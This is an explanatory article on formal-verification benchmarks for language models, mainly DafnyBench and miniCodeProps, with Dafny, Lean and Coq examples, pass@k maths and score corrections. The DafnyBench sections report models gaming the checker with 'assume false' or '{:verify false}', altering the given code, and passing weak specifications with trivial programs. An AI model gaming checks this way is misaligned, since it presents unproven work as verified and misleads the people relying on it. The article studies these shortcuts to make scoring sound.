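# Benchmarks for formal verification with language models: what the Dafny, Lean and Coq suites measure and what they leave out

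## What a verification benchmark gives the model and what it asks for

Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to show that a program or a mathematical theorem meets a precise statement. Unlike testing, which can reveal bugs only on the inputs tried, a proof covers every input that the statement allows. Engineers have verified compilers, operating-system kernels and file systems this way, but the method has stayed rare because it takes so much work. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) cites a project on Haskell's containers library that needed 8.9 lines of proof for each line of code.

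Language models can write programs and proofs, so researchers have built benchmarks to measure how much of this work the models can take over. A benchmark is a collection of task files, each with something missing that the model has to fill in. A set of scripts called the scoring harness then inserts the answer into the file and runs the checker to decide whether the answer counts. In the benchmarks covered here, the checker is usually Dafny, Verus, Lean or Coq. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus verifies Rust programs. Both are automatic verifiers, which turn an annotated program into logical formulas and pass them to a solver. Lean and Coq are proof assistants, in which the user writes the proof and a small trusted program checks each step. Coq's developers renamed it Rocq in 2025, but the old name still appears in several benchmarks.

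What a score means depends heavily on which piece was missing from the file.

### The four parts of a verified program

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, distinguish a description in ordinary language, a specification in a formal language, the code that runs, and the proof that the code meets the specification. A sorting function is enough to show all four. Its description might be "put a list of natural numbers into ascending order". In Lean the specification takes two lines:

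```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

Here `f` stands for any function from lists to lists. For every list `xs`, no element of the output may be larger than a later one, and the output must be a permutation of `xs`, meaning that it contains the same numbers, each equally often. The specification does not include an algorithm. One implementation that meets it is insertion sort, which sorts the tail of the list and then inserts the head where it belongs.

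```lean
def place (a : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | []      => [a]
  | b :: bs => if a ≤ b then a :: b :: bs else b :: place a bs

def mySort : List Nat → List Nat
  | []        => []
  | a :: rest => place a (mySort rest)
```

The proof is by far the longest part. It has to show that placing a number in an ordered list keeps the list ordered, and that `place` adds only that number and otherwise just rearranges the list. Induction on the list then extends both facts to `mySort`. In *Week 9*, the page of Lean course notes this example is based on, six lines of program need about sixty lines of proof.

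The placement of the signature, code, conditions and proof in a file depends on the tool. In a proof assistant, as Bursuc and colleagues explain, the function's signature and code form a definition, while the conditions and their proof form a separate theorem. A benchmark builder can therefore delete the proof without changing the program. In Dafny and Verus, the signature and conditions appear together at the top, and the proof is scattered through the code as annotations, so deleting it means removing lines from the body of the program.

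### Weak specifications

Suppose the author of the specification had written only the half about order. In Dafny, where the keyword `ensures` introduces a postcondition (a condition that must hold when the method returns), the task could look like this, already with an answer in it:

```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
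{
  ys := [];
}
```

The method ignores its input and returns the empty list. An empty list has no two elements out of order, so the postcondition holds and Dafny accepts the program. A specification that some wrong programs also satisfy is called weak. Adding a second postcondition, `ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)`, fixes this one by requiring every number to occur as often in the output as in the input. Dafny then rejects the program. In *Insertion sort exercise*, Appel (2013) has Princeton students discover the same weakness by proving that a "sort" which fills the array with zeros meets the ordering condition. Repairing the specification with multisets is optional, for the more serious students.

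The permutation half is just as weak alone, since a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Even *Week 9*, a text written to teach specifications, gets this detail wrong. Its example of a function that would pass is one that returns the empty list, but the empty list is a permutation only of itself.

No checker can catch the problem, because the program does meet the formal statement, but the statement doesn't capture the description. Bursuc and colleagues saw models give trivial solutions where specifications were weak, and they regard such tasks as valid but different from the ones intended. That is a fair view of what the checker tests, but if one of these tasks is called "sort", a reader would be wrong to take a pass as evidence that the model can write a verified sort.

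A specification can also reveal too much of the program. Dafny's getting-started guide specifies the absolute value of `x`, first requiring only that the result be at least zero, which the constant 0 satisfies. The complete version requires the result to equal `x` when `x` is non-negative and `-x` otherwise, which is practically the program, so a model has little to do beyond copying it into the body. Sorting is a better test in this respect because a specification that requires an ordered permutation of the input leaves much of the algorithm for the model to work out.

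### How Dafny and Verus check a program

The author of a Dafny program writes preconditions with `requires`, postconditions with `ensures`, and inside the body whatever further annotations the verifier needs. The most important of these is the loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop and after every pass through it. A very small program shows why it is necessary:

```dafny
method CountUp(n: nat) returns (i: nat)
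  ensures i == n
{
  i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
  { i := i + 1; }
}
```

Dafny does not run the loop, and it cannot know in advance how many passes there will be. It generates formulas called verification conditions, whose truth guarantees that the annotations hold. For this method the main ones are:

- On entry, `0 <= n`.
- For one pass through the body, if `i <= n` and `i < n`, then `i + 1 <= n`.
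- On exit, if `i <= n` and `i < n` is false, then `i == n`.

These go to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that determines whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied. Z3 looks for values that would make a condition false, and if it proves there are none, the condition holds. Without the invariant, the exit condition becomes "if `i < n` is false, then `i == n`", which is false when `i` is 5 and `n` is 3. The real program never reaches that state, but the formula doesn't exclude it. Dafny also checks that the loop terminates and that array accesses stay within bounds.

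Calls between methods follow the same principle. When Dafny proves an assertion after a call, it may use the postconditions of the called method and nothing about its body. Verus works this way too. The following function is a smaller relative of the example in Verus' *Preconditions (requires clauses)*:

```rust
fn quadruple(x: i8) -> (y: i8)
    requires -32 <= x < 32,
    ensures y == 4 * x,
{
    let d = x + x;
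    d + d
}
```

An `i8` holds values from −128 to 127, so without the `requires` line Verus reports a possible arithmetic overflow. Without the `ensures` line the function verifies, but a caller that asserts `quadruple(10)` to be 40 gets an error, even though the function returns 40. A weak postcondition therefore makes correct callers fail verification, as well as letting incorrect implementations pass.

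A verifier may fail to prove a true assertion. Verus' *SMT solving and automation* explains that no algorithm can prove every true formula of this kind, and that Z3 works under a resource limit. Z3 cannot in general invent loop invariants. It handles statements about "all" or "some" elements by matching patterns, which can miss the instance the proof needs, and it does not try every pair of sequences that might be equal. Adding an `assert` that two particular sequences are equal can make a stuck proof succeed. Such invariants and assertions are called proof hints. Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024), in *DafnyBench*, delete these hints from working programs and ask models to restore them.

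Dafny gives fairly little feedback after a failure. It points to the assertion it could not prove and describes what it was trying to prove there. A model cannot tell from that message alone whether the program is wrong or the solver needs another hint, and according to the getting-started guide, people also find the two hard to tell apart. Timeouts are harder to diagnose because Dafny by default groups all the assertions of a definition into one batch, which can make it difficult to see which of them is slow. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) reports that seemingly small changes in the structure of a proof can affect the solver's performance, and that a file can fail as a whole even though every obligation in it verifies in isolation. A Dafny benchmark therefore partly measures skill at handling the solver, Z3, which is related to but distinct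 from knowing why a program is correct.

### How Lean and Coq check a proof

In a proof assistant the user proves a statement with tactics, which are commands that each transform what remains to be proved. This Coq proof shows that adding zero on the right changes nothing:

```coq
Theorem plus_zero : forall n : nat, n + 0 = n.
Proof.
  induction n as [| m IH].
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. rewrite IH. reflexivity.
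Qed.
```

At every point Coq displays the proof state, consisting of the available hypotheses and the current goal. The `induction` tactic splits the theorem into two goals. One is `0 + 0 = 0`, which `reflexivity` closes, because both sides compute to the same number. For the other, the proof state reads as follows, with `S m` meaning the number after `m`:

```
m : nat
IH : m + 0 = m
----------------
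S m + 0 = S m
```

`simpl` unfolds the addition and turns the left side into `S (m + 0)`. `rewrite IH` replaces `m + 0` with `m`, and the two sides match. As they run, the tactics build a complete formal proof, and at `Qed` a part of Coq called the kernel checks that proof against the theorem. Bayazıt and colleagues stress how small Coq's trusted base is, since the kernel has to check every proof, even one produced by an experimental or buggy tactic. Dafny users also have to trust the translation into formulas and the solver.

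Lean is built on the same plan. Here is one of the lemmas that the sorting proof needs, that `place a xs` is a permutation of `a` followed by `xs`:

```lean
theorem place_perm (a : Nat) (xs : List Nat) :
    (place a xs).Perm (a :: xs) := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => exact List.Perm.refl _
  | cons b bs ih =>
    simp only [place]
    split
    · exact List.Perm.refl _
    · exact (List.Perm.cons b ih).trans (List.Perm.swap a b bs)
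```

The `split` tactic separates the two branches of the `if` in `place`. When `a` goes to the front, the two lists are identical. Otherwise, the proof applies the induction hypothesis `ih` to the tail and then swaps two neighbouring elements.

When a tactic fails, Lean and Coq report where it failed, typically with the goal at that point, and when a proof stops too early, they show the goals that remain open. This is more informative than a failed assertion in Dafny, provided the model sees it. A person working in Lean sees the proof state after every step, but Bursuc and colleagues had their models submit whole files and passed back the errors, so by their account a model saw the proof state only five times per task. They suspect that models need to be used differently with automatic verifiers than with proof assistants. The results of comparing Dafny and Lean under the same set-up partly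 reflect how well that set-up suits each tool.

### Counting attempts: pass@k

A model asked the same question twice will often give two different answers, so a score needs a rule for counting attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. Running exactly k attempts per task gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed a steadier estimate: draw n samples for each task, with n at least as large as k, count the c samples that pass, compute

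$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and average the result over all tasks. The denominator, also written C(n,k), is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The numerator, C(n−c,k), is the number of ways to choose k samples that all failed. The fraction is then the chance that k samples picked at random from the n contain no success.

If three of ten samples verify, the estimate for pass@1 is 0.3. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. This combinatorial formula is unbiased because any k of the n samples are themselves a fair run of k attempts, and the formula averages over all such runs. Putting the observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.83 here, but Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased. For k above 1, it is too low on average because (1 − p)^k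 is a convex function of p, so random error in p raises the average of that term.

Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per task for k up to 100. They also found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are, rises with k. A model's pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore come from different temperatures.

For ordinary code, pass@k is somewhat unrealistic because it assumes a user who can pick the one good program out of k. Chen and colleagues note that this presupposes an oracle that knows the tests. In verification the user has such an oracle, because anyone with a specification and a copy of Dafny can run all k answers and keep one that verifies. A high pass@100 is therefore useful in practice, though it requires extra attempts. It is less useful when the specification is weak, because more attempts also mean more chances to hit on a trivial solution.

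Many verification benchmarks do not sample independently. Loughridge and colleagues allow up to ten attempts per program and return Dafny's error message after each failure; Bursuc and colleagues allow five on most tasks, also with error messages. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists independent samples among the pass@k estimator's assumptions, but an attempt that responds to an error message depends on the attempt before it. Success within ten such attempts is a sensible measure, and probably closer to how people work with these tools, but it is not pass@10 and the formula cannot convert one into the other.

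### The types of task

The same source file can yield different tasks. DafnyBench supplies the implementation and withholds only the hints. Bursuc and colleagues took programs from DafnyBench and deleted the implementation too, so the model must generate both a program and a proof that it meets the given formal specification. This task is called vericoding. FVAPPS supplies a plain-language description alongside the specification. VERINA, CLEVER and VerifyThisBench include tasks that start from the description alone, and VeriBench starts from a documented Python program.

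In other suites, the model receives a formal statement and only has to write the proof. miniCodeProps uses statements about small Lean programs, and CoqStoq uses lemmas from existing Coq projects. Bayazıt and colleagues also drew their tasks from two existing Coq projects. miniF2F and PutnamBench use competition problems, and LeanDojo uses theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. None of these three involves a program. One task in ProofNet is to translate a theorem from ordinary language into a formal statement. Scoring that task requires deciding whether two formal statements are equivalent, meaning that each can be proved from the other.

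| Task | The task file contains | The model writes | Suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in proof hints | Specification and implementation | Loop invariants and assertions | DafnyBench, by Loughridge and colleagues |
| Proving properties of small programs | Implementation and a formal property | Proof | miniCodeProps |
| Proving lemmas in existing projects | Formal lemma, often with surrounding code and earlier lemmas | Proof | CoqStoq; the case study by Bayazıt and colleagues |
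| Proving mathematical theorems | Formal statement | Proof | miniF2F, PutnamBench, LeanDojo |
| Translating statements | Theorem in ordinary language | Formal statement | ProofNet |
| Writing everything from a description | Description; in VeriBench, a documented Python program | Specification, implementation and proof | VERINA, CLEVER, VerifyThisBench, VeriBench |
| Vericoding | Specification; in FVAPPS, also a description | Implementation and proof | The vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues; FVAPPS |

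## Restoring removed proof hints in Dafny programs: DafnyBench

Restoring proof hints is the narrowest task in the table above, since the model writes neither the program nor its specification. Several groups have tested models on DafnyBench since 2024, so its scores provide a fairly long record of progress. Interpreting them takes some care because about a quarter of the programs need no hints.

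### Where the programs come from

Most of DafnyBench comes from GitHub. Loughridge and colleagues collected the public Dafny files posted there before the end of 2023, about 15,000 in all. Many were near-copies of one another, which they detected with minhash, a method for estimating how much two files overlap. It treats each file as a set of short word sequences and measures the overlap of two such sets A and B by their Jaccard similarity:

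$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A hash function assigns every sequence a number. The chance that A and B have the same smallest number equals J(A,B), so the share of matches over many hash functions estimates J(A,B). Keeping one file from each group of near-copies left about 5,000 files.

DafnyBench then kept only the files that verified under Dafny 4.3.0. It also took out the files from an earlier suite, Clover, and added them back separately. Of the remaining 1,112 files, 374 had no postconditions and 459 had no assertions or invariants to delete. These groups overlap, and removing both left 556 programs. Judging by the repository names, many are coursework ("CS494-final-project", "Formal-Methods-Project"), though the list also includes a proof of the Paxos protocol and code from a systems research project.

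The other 226 programs come from two older suites. Clover contributed 62 hand-written textbook programs with one method each, built to test a checker that compares a program's code, documentation and annotations with one another. The checker accepted 87% of the correct programs and rejected all the incorrect ones. The remaining 164 come from dafny-synthesis, which used GPT-4 to translate problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, into Dafny. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) put the average program in both suites at about 19 lines and describe the translated exercises as entry-level. Loughridge and colleagues worried that a suite translated by GPT-4 would leave out problems too hard for GPT-4, and they saw the human-verified GitHub programs as a way to offset this.

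*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) reports that DafnyBench programs average 53 lines and that the longest has 41,375 lines. The second figure must be a mistake, since the longest file in Loughridge and colleagues' count has only 28,736 characters. The 41,375 figure is close to the combined length of all 782 programs.

### The task on one program

This binary search follows one that Loughridge and colleagues print, slightly shortened and with its hints already gone:

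```dafny
method Search(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (k: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] == x
  ensures k == -1 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != x
{
  var lo, hi := 0, a.Length - 1;
  while lo <= hi
  {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] < x { lo := mid + 1; }
    else if a[mid] > x { hi := mid - 1; }
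    else { return mid; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

Loughridge and colleagues left no comments to mark where the invariants had been, because such markers would make the task easier and real code doesn't have them. They prompt the model to return the complete program, with the strongest possible annotations added and every given line unchanged.

If the model returns the file unchanged, Dafny reports two errors. One is that `a[mid]` may be out of range. Without an invariant, Dafny cannot rule out that `lo` and `hi` are both −3, which would make `mid` −3 too. The other error concerns the final `return -1`, where Dafny can use only the fact that `lo` exceeds `hi`, which doesn't establish whether `x` is in the array.

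Suppose the model's first attempt adds only the bounds:

```dafny
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi + 1 <= a.Length
```

The range error disappears and the postcondition error stays. The harness sends Dafny's message back, and on its second attempt the model adds the missing fact:

```dafny
    invariant forall i ::
      0 <= i < a.Length && !(lo <= i <= hi) ==> a[i] != x
```

In words, `x` does not occur outside the range from `lo` to `hi`. This holds at the start, when the range is the whole array. It stays true because the array is sorted, so if `a[mid]` is smaller than `x`, every element before it is too. When the loop ends, the range is empty, so `x` is not in the array and the postcondition follows.

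A model gets up to ten attempts of this kind, and the harness stops at the first success. An attempt succeeds if it meets three conditions:

- Dafny verifies the returned program.
- The program still has all its original preconditions and postconditions.
- The program doesn't contain `assume false` or `{:verify false}`.

The last condition is necessary because both `{:verify false}` and `assume false` let a program pass without a real proof. The first makes Dafny skip a method, and the second makes every later claim hold trivially, since anything follows from a contradiction. Loughridge and colleagues show the binary search with `assume false` in place of the invariants. Dafny reports three items verified and no errors, just as it does for the version with the invariants.

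These conditions protect the specification better than the code. The model returns the whole file, so it can also change the algorithm. Banerjee and colleagues show a model replacing `b := a + 1` with `b := a` instead of finding invariants for the original program, and report that the original checks do not reliably catch such changes. Some older scores may therefore be a little too high.

The binary search also has a weak specification. A method that always returns −2 satisfies both postconditions, because −2 is neither a valid index nor −1. This does little harm in DafnyBench as long as the model doesn't change the code, but it would matter a lot if the model had to write it.

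### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In the original 2024 tests, Claude 3 Opus did best, solving 67.8% of the programs, followed by GPT-4 Turbo with 59.8%, GPT-4o with 59.3% and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 44.0%. CodeLlama-7b, a small open model, solved 28.0%. Without a model, Dafny verified 26.9% of the stripped programs. Programs were harder when they were longer or had lost more hint text. The best models solved about 54% on the first attempt and levelled off at around 65% after five attempts. Loughridge and colleagues took this as a sign that the models made poor use of Dafny's error messages, or that the task was too hard for them.

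Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with the original programs, prompts and ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 85.2% and Grok Code 82.1%. GPT-5 scored only 72.0%, probably more because of the set-up than the model. Bursuc and colleagues attribute the low score to the limit on output length. They had doubled it to about 8,000 tokens, but a model that reasons at length before answering could still reach it, and after three unsuccessful retries the attempt counted as failed. For some models they tested only a sample of the programs, as small as 278.

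Their results table also gives a model union of 96.8%, the share of programs that at least one model solved. The abstract rounds this down to 96% and reports a rise from 68% over the year, which compares one model in 2024 with seven pooled models in 2025. The best single-model score rose from 68% to 89%, still a large gain for about a year.

DafnyPro, the system of Banerjee and colleagues, reached 86.2% with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 85.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, again in ten attempts. It adds three things to the basic loop:

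- **A code check.** DafnyPro uses Dafny's own parser to strip the annotations from the model's answer and rejects the answer if what remains differs from the original program.
- **Pruning.** Models often add an invariant that the proof doesn't need and that Dafny can't establish. DafnyPro deletes such invariants and tries the proof again, which saves the model from spending attempts on repairing them.
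- **Proof strategies.** An expert wrote eight general pieces of advice for the model to draw on. One is to add `assert a[..] == a[..a.Length]` after a loop, because Dafny may not notice that the slice up to the array's length is the whole array.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strategies brought the largest gain, about 10 points, while pruning added 3 and repairing the benchmark added another 3.6. Banerjee and colleagues found that 70 of the 782 stripped programs did not compile, because the script that deleted the hints had sometimes removed the first line of a long invariant but left the rest. A model working on the original files has to remove these leftover lines before it can prove anything. Models can evidently do this, since the 2025 models between them left only about 25 programs unsolved and so must have solved at least 45 of the damaged ones.

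Banerjee and colleagues also fine-tuned two small open models on larger models' annotation attempts. Using DafnyPro and five attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model verified 68% of 197 programs held out from training, and two versions of the 14-billion-parameter model combined verified 70%. Both results are close to that of Claude 3 Opus in 2024.

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gave the model up to 20 attempts, a running summary of lessons from earlier attempts, and a second language model that checked for cheating. Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%). GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort verified 88.9%, or 92.0% when it could also add helper lemmas. In a single attempt, Gemini verified 68.5% of the programs, but GPT-5.5 verified only 54.6%, surprisingly close to what the best models managed on a first try in 2024. The 2024 models gained roughly 14 points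 from further attempts, while GPT-5.5 gained 34. GPT-5.5 had twice as many attempts and a better system around it, but most of its improvement came within the first five attempts, so recent models do seem to make much better use of the error messages.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, report 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 90.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores come from a different version of the task, which used a held-out part of DafnyBench, allowed up to 20 turns in which the model could run Dafny or the program itself, and required the model to leave the specification unchanged. It also counted termination measures and calls to lemmas among the annotations to restore. Reinforcement learning in this environment raised an open model with 35 billion parameters from 67.4% to 76.7%, while training the same model to imitate the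 reference proofs lowered it to 60.9%. Ma and colleagues argue that imitation did worse because a finished proof shows what the answer looks like but not what to try after a failure.

In a second experiment they also deleted the implementations, and the scores rose to 97.6% for Opus 4.7 and 92.7% for Sonnet 4.6. A model that writes its own program can choose one that is easy to prove, whereas in hint restoration it has to find invariants for somebody else's code. Weak specifications, like that of the binary search, may also help.

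### Programs that need no hints

Loughridge and colleagues had already removed scraped files without any hints, but many of the remaining hints turned out to be unnecessary. Dafny verifies these programs even after the hints are gone:

| Source | Programs | Verify without hints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 556 | 113 | 20% |
| Clover | 62 | 23 | 37% |
| dafny-synthesis | 164 | 72 | 44% |
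| All | 782 | 208 | 27% |

The total is 26.6%, slightly below the 26.9% in the results, which would be 210 programs. Either way, a model can pass about a quarter of DafnyBench by returning the file unchanged. According to Loughridge and colleagues, CodeLlama mostly copied or lightly edited programs that verified without hints and failed on those that needed them.

A fairer score counts only the programs that need help. If s is the reported score and b the share that Dafny verifies alone, the success rate on the remaining programs is

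$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

For Claude 3 Opus this gives (0.678 − 0.269)/(1 − 0.269), or about 56%. Opus solved about 530 programs, but 210 of those needed no hints, which leaves 320 of the 572 programs that did. The same correction lowers GPT-3.5 Turbo from 44% to 23% and CodeLlama from 28% to under 2%.

| Tested by | Model | Attempts | All programs | Programs that need hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loughridge and colleagues | None | – | 26.9% | 0% |
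| Loughridge and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | 10 | 67.8% | about 56% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 89.2% | about 85% |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DafnyPro | 10 | 86.2% | about 81% |
| Breen and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro with AxDafny | up to 20 | 92.7% | about 90% |

The formula assumes that the model passes every program that needs no hints. But a model can fail one of these by adding an invariant that Dafny can't prove, which the prompt encourages by asking for the strongest possible annotations. The corrected rates are therefore lower bounds if the baseline is right. The baseline may have shifted since 2024, because the later tests used newer versions of Dafny and Banerjee and colleagues repaired the damaged files, some of which may need no hints once they compile. The table omits Ma and colleagues' scores because the baseline for their held-out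 programs could be different.

The correction matters most for the lower-scoring systems. It widens the gap between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.1 from 21 points to 29, but hardly changes the results for the strongest systems, which solve most of the programs with or without it.

### What the task leaves out

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) attributes the effort of verification to two tasks, writing the specification and constructing the proof. As an example of the first, Tan cites a project in which expert mathematicians needed a month to state one intermediate theorem in Lean. DafnyBench does not test specification writing, as Loughridge and colleagues acknowledge, and it tests only part of proof construction, because the lemmas stay in the file. Banerjee and colleagues count 182 of the 782 programs as having no loops,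 so these programs need no loop invariants.

In some programs, the specification nearly repeats the code. Loughridge and colleagues give the example of the Clover method `Triple`, whose postcondition is `r == 3*x` and whose body assigns `x*3` to `r`. Dafny can verify this without hints. The 782 programs are also less varied than their number suggests. When Bursuc and colleagues later split DafnyBench into 443 single-method tasks, a similarity check flagged 42% of them as near-duplicates.

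Every program fits in a single file, so the model never has to find a definition elsewhere in a project or work with an external library. The answers are also public, since the annotated originals were on GitHub before 2024 and the benchmark's repository contains the solved version of every program. Loughridge and colleagues list their sources and ask developers not to train on them, but a recent model may well have been trained on many of the proofs, so its score could partly reflect memorization.

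Ma and colleagues' results on another suite, SWE-Proof, suggest that the same kind of task can get much harder. SWE-Proof consists of Python programs that model real changes to well-known software projects. Its specifications have a median length of 117 lines, against 16 in DafnyBench, and for annotation repair Ma and colleagues left out every program whose reference proof contains no annotations. Before training, the open model that restored the annotations in 67.4% of DafnyBench programs did so in 3.1% of SWE-Proof programs. Its DafnyBench score would therefore have been a poor guide to its initial score on SWE-Proof, though training on SWE-Proof raised that score to 68.8%.

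Current models can also do much more in Dafny than restore hints. Wesselink and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, under human supervision, to verify 37 complex algorithms starting from their published descriptions, many within hours or a few days. Finding the invariants was the fifth of ten steps. Before that, the model wrote the pseudocode and the specification, which a human reviewed and locked, and tested a Python version of the algorithm on random inputs. Afterwards it tested the invariants on actual runs, wrote the lemmas and got Dafny to verify the complete file.

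## Proving properties of small Lean programs: miniCodeProps

In Lean the model has to write the whole proof, whereas in DafnyBench it writes only hints for Z3, which does most of the reasoning. *miniCodeProps* (Lohn and Welleck, 2024) tests whether models can write Lean proofs for 201 properties of short programs. Each task consists of a program and a formal statement about it, followed by `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which the model has to replace.

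### Why the suite is small

Researchers had often tested models on proofs from large projects such as CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Coq. When a model fails on such a proof, it is hard to tell whether it was unable to do the proof or lost track of the many definitions that the lemma depends on. Lohn and Welleck wanted to test proving ability alone. They compare their tasks to interview questions, since an engineer who works in a complicated codebase should still be able to solve a self-contained problem. They based the suite on miniF2F, a set of self-contained competition problems. A small suite also takes less compute to run, which matters because a prover may call its language model many times for each property.

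miniCodeProps also tests whether skill at mathematics carries over to programs. Most Lean provers had been trained on Mathlib, but proofs about programs involve unfamiliar definitions and often need different tactics.

### Tons of Inductive Problems

The properties come from Tons of Inductive Problems (TIP), a collection that Claessen, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *TIP*, assembled to compare automatic provers on proofs by induction. These proofs are hard to automate because the obvious induction often gets stuck. Suppose a prover has to show that reversing a list twice gives back the original. For a list `x :: xs`, the inner reversal produces `reverse xs ++ [x]`, so the goal becomes

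```
reverse (reverse xs ++ [x]) = x :: xs
```

The induction hypothesis is `reverse (reverse xs) = xs`, which doesn't match anything in the goal. The prover first has to find the lemma `reverse (ys ++ [x]) = x :: reverse ys`, for every list `ys`, and prove it by a separate induction.

TIP started with 340 problems. Of these, 85 came from tests of an older prover, IsaPlanner. Claessen and colleagues call them relatively easy, since only 15 need an extra lemma of this kind. Another 50 came from work on discovering such lemmas and are generally a bit harder. The other 205 were new and included sorting problems that Claessen and colleagues offered as challenges. As far as they knew, no prover had yet solved these fully automatically.

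Lohn and Welleck set aside the files that were mainly about mathematical induction and translated three others from Haskell into Lean by hand. This gave them 95 functions. They divide the properties as follows:

| Group | Numbers | Lists | Trees | Heaps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple properties (easy) | 21 | 84 | 5 | 0 | 110 |
| Termination lemmas (medium) | 3 | 22 | 0 | 3 | 28 |
| Sorting algorithms (hard) | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 63 |

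The IsaPlanner problems cover the same subjects as the easy group, so they probably supplied most of it. Lohn and Welleck mention human-written proofs only for the termination lemmas, so for the other properties, a translation error could have produced a false statement that no model can prove.

### A simple property, step by step

One of the easy properties concerns a function that inserts a number into a list before the first larger element. Slightly rewritten, it reads:

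```lean
def ins (n : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | []      => [n]
  | b :: bs =>
    if n < b then n :: b :: bs
    else b :: ins n bs
```

It is almost the same as `place` in the sorting example at the start. The task is to prove that inserting an element makes the list longer by one. GPT-4 found this proof, given here with the variables renamed:

```lean
theorem ins_length (n : Nat) (l : List Nat) :
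    (ins n l).length = l.length + 1 := by
  induction l with
  | nil => simp [ins]
  | cons b bs ih =>
    simp [ins]
    split_ifs
    · simp
    · simp [ih]
```

`induction l` gives one case for the empty list and one for a list `b :: bs`. In the first case, `simp [ins]` finishes the proof. `simp` is Lean's simplifier, which rewrites the goal using a stored set of facts, and `[ins]` adds the definition of `ins` to that set. `simp` replaces `ins n []` with `[n]`, and both sides simplify to 1.

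The second case comes with the induction hypothesis `ih`, which is `(ins n bs).length = bs.length + 1`. Here `simp [ins]` unfolds the definition but can't decide which branch of the `if` applies, so it leaves this goal:

```
(if n < b then n :: b :: bs else b :: ins n bs).length
  = bs.length + 1 + 1
```

`split_ifs` splits the goal into two, one for each branch. If `n` is smaller than `b`, the list on the left is `bs` with two elements in front, and `simp` proves the goal by counting them. Otherwise the list is `b :: ins n bs`, and `simp [ih]` subtracts 1 from both sides, which leaves exactly the induction hypothesis.

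The proof is short because it follows the recursion of the program. Lohn and Welleck chose this example because `ins` is not in Mathlib, so the model had to reason about code it had not seen. Mathlib lacks this exact definition, but its `List.orderedInsert` works in nearly the same way.

Another easy property, which needs slightly more thought, states that pairing off a list `xs` with `ys ++ zs` gives the same result as pairing the first part of `xs` with `ys` and the rest with `zs`. GPT-4 proved this by induction on `ys`. Each step also removes an element from `xs`, so an induction hypothesis about the original `xs` would be useless. GPT-4 therefore wrote `generalizing xs`, which makes the hypothesis hold for every `xs`.

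### Termination lemmas

By default, Lean accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it terminates. Without this rule, someone could define `f n` as `f n + 1` and then prove that 0 equals 1. Lean finds this proof automatically when each recursive call takes an obvious part of the input, such as the tail of a list. TIP's format doesn't require termination proofs, so Lohn and Welleck had to write four for the sorting algorithms. They then removed the proofs of the 28 lemmas supporting these termination proofs, some of which had taken hours to write, and turned the lemmas into tasks.

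Heapsort needs one of these proofs. It stores the numbers in a heap, a binary tree with the smallest number at the top. To read them out in order, it takes the top number, merges the two branches into a new heap and repeats. The new heap isn't a part of the old one, so Lean can't tell that it is smaller. The missing fact is

```lean
numElem (hmerge p q) < numElem (MyHeap.node p x q)
```

where `numElem` counts the elements of a heap, `hmerge` merges two heaps, and the right-hand side is a heap with `x` at the top and branches `p` and `q`. Merging keeps every element, so the left side equals `numElem p + numElem q`, and the right side is one more. The count is a natural number that falls with every call, so the calls must end.

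Such lemmas are tedious, and Lean users would gladly hand them over to a model, but not every suite tests them. The Lean tasks in *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, do not require the model to supply simple termination proofs.

### Sorting and program equivalence

For each sorting algorithm, the suite has several properties to prove. The ones for heapsort are:

| Property | Meaning |
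|---|---|
| `ordered (hsort xs)` | The output is in ascending order |
| `count x (hsort xs) = count x xs` | Every number `x` occurs as often in the output as in the input |
| `isPermutation (hsort xs) xs` | The output is a permutation of the input |
| `hsort xs = isort xs` | Heapsort and insertion sort return the same list |

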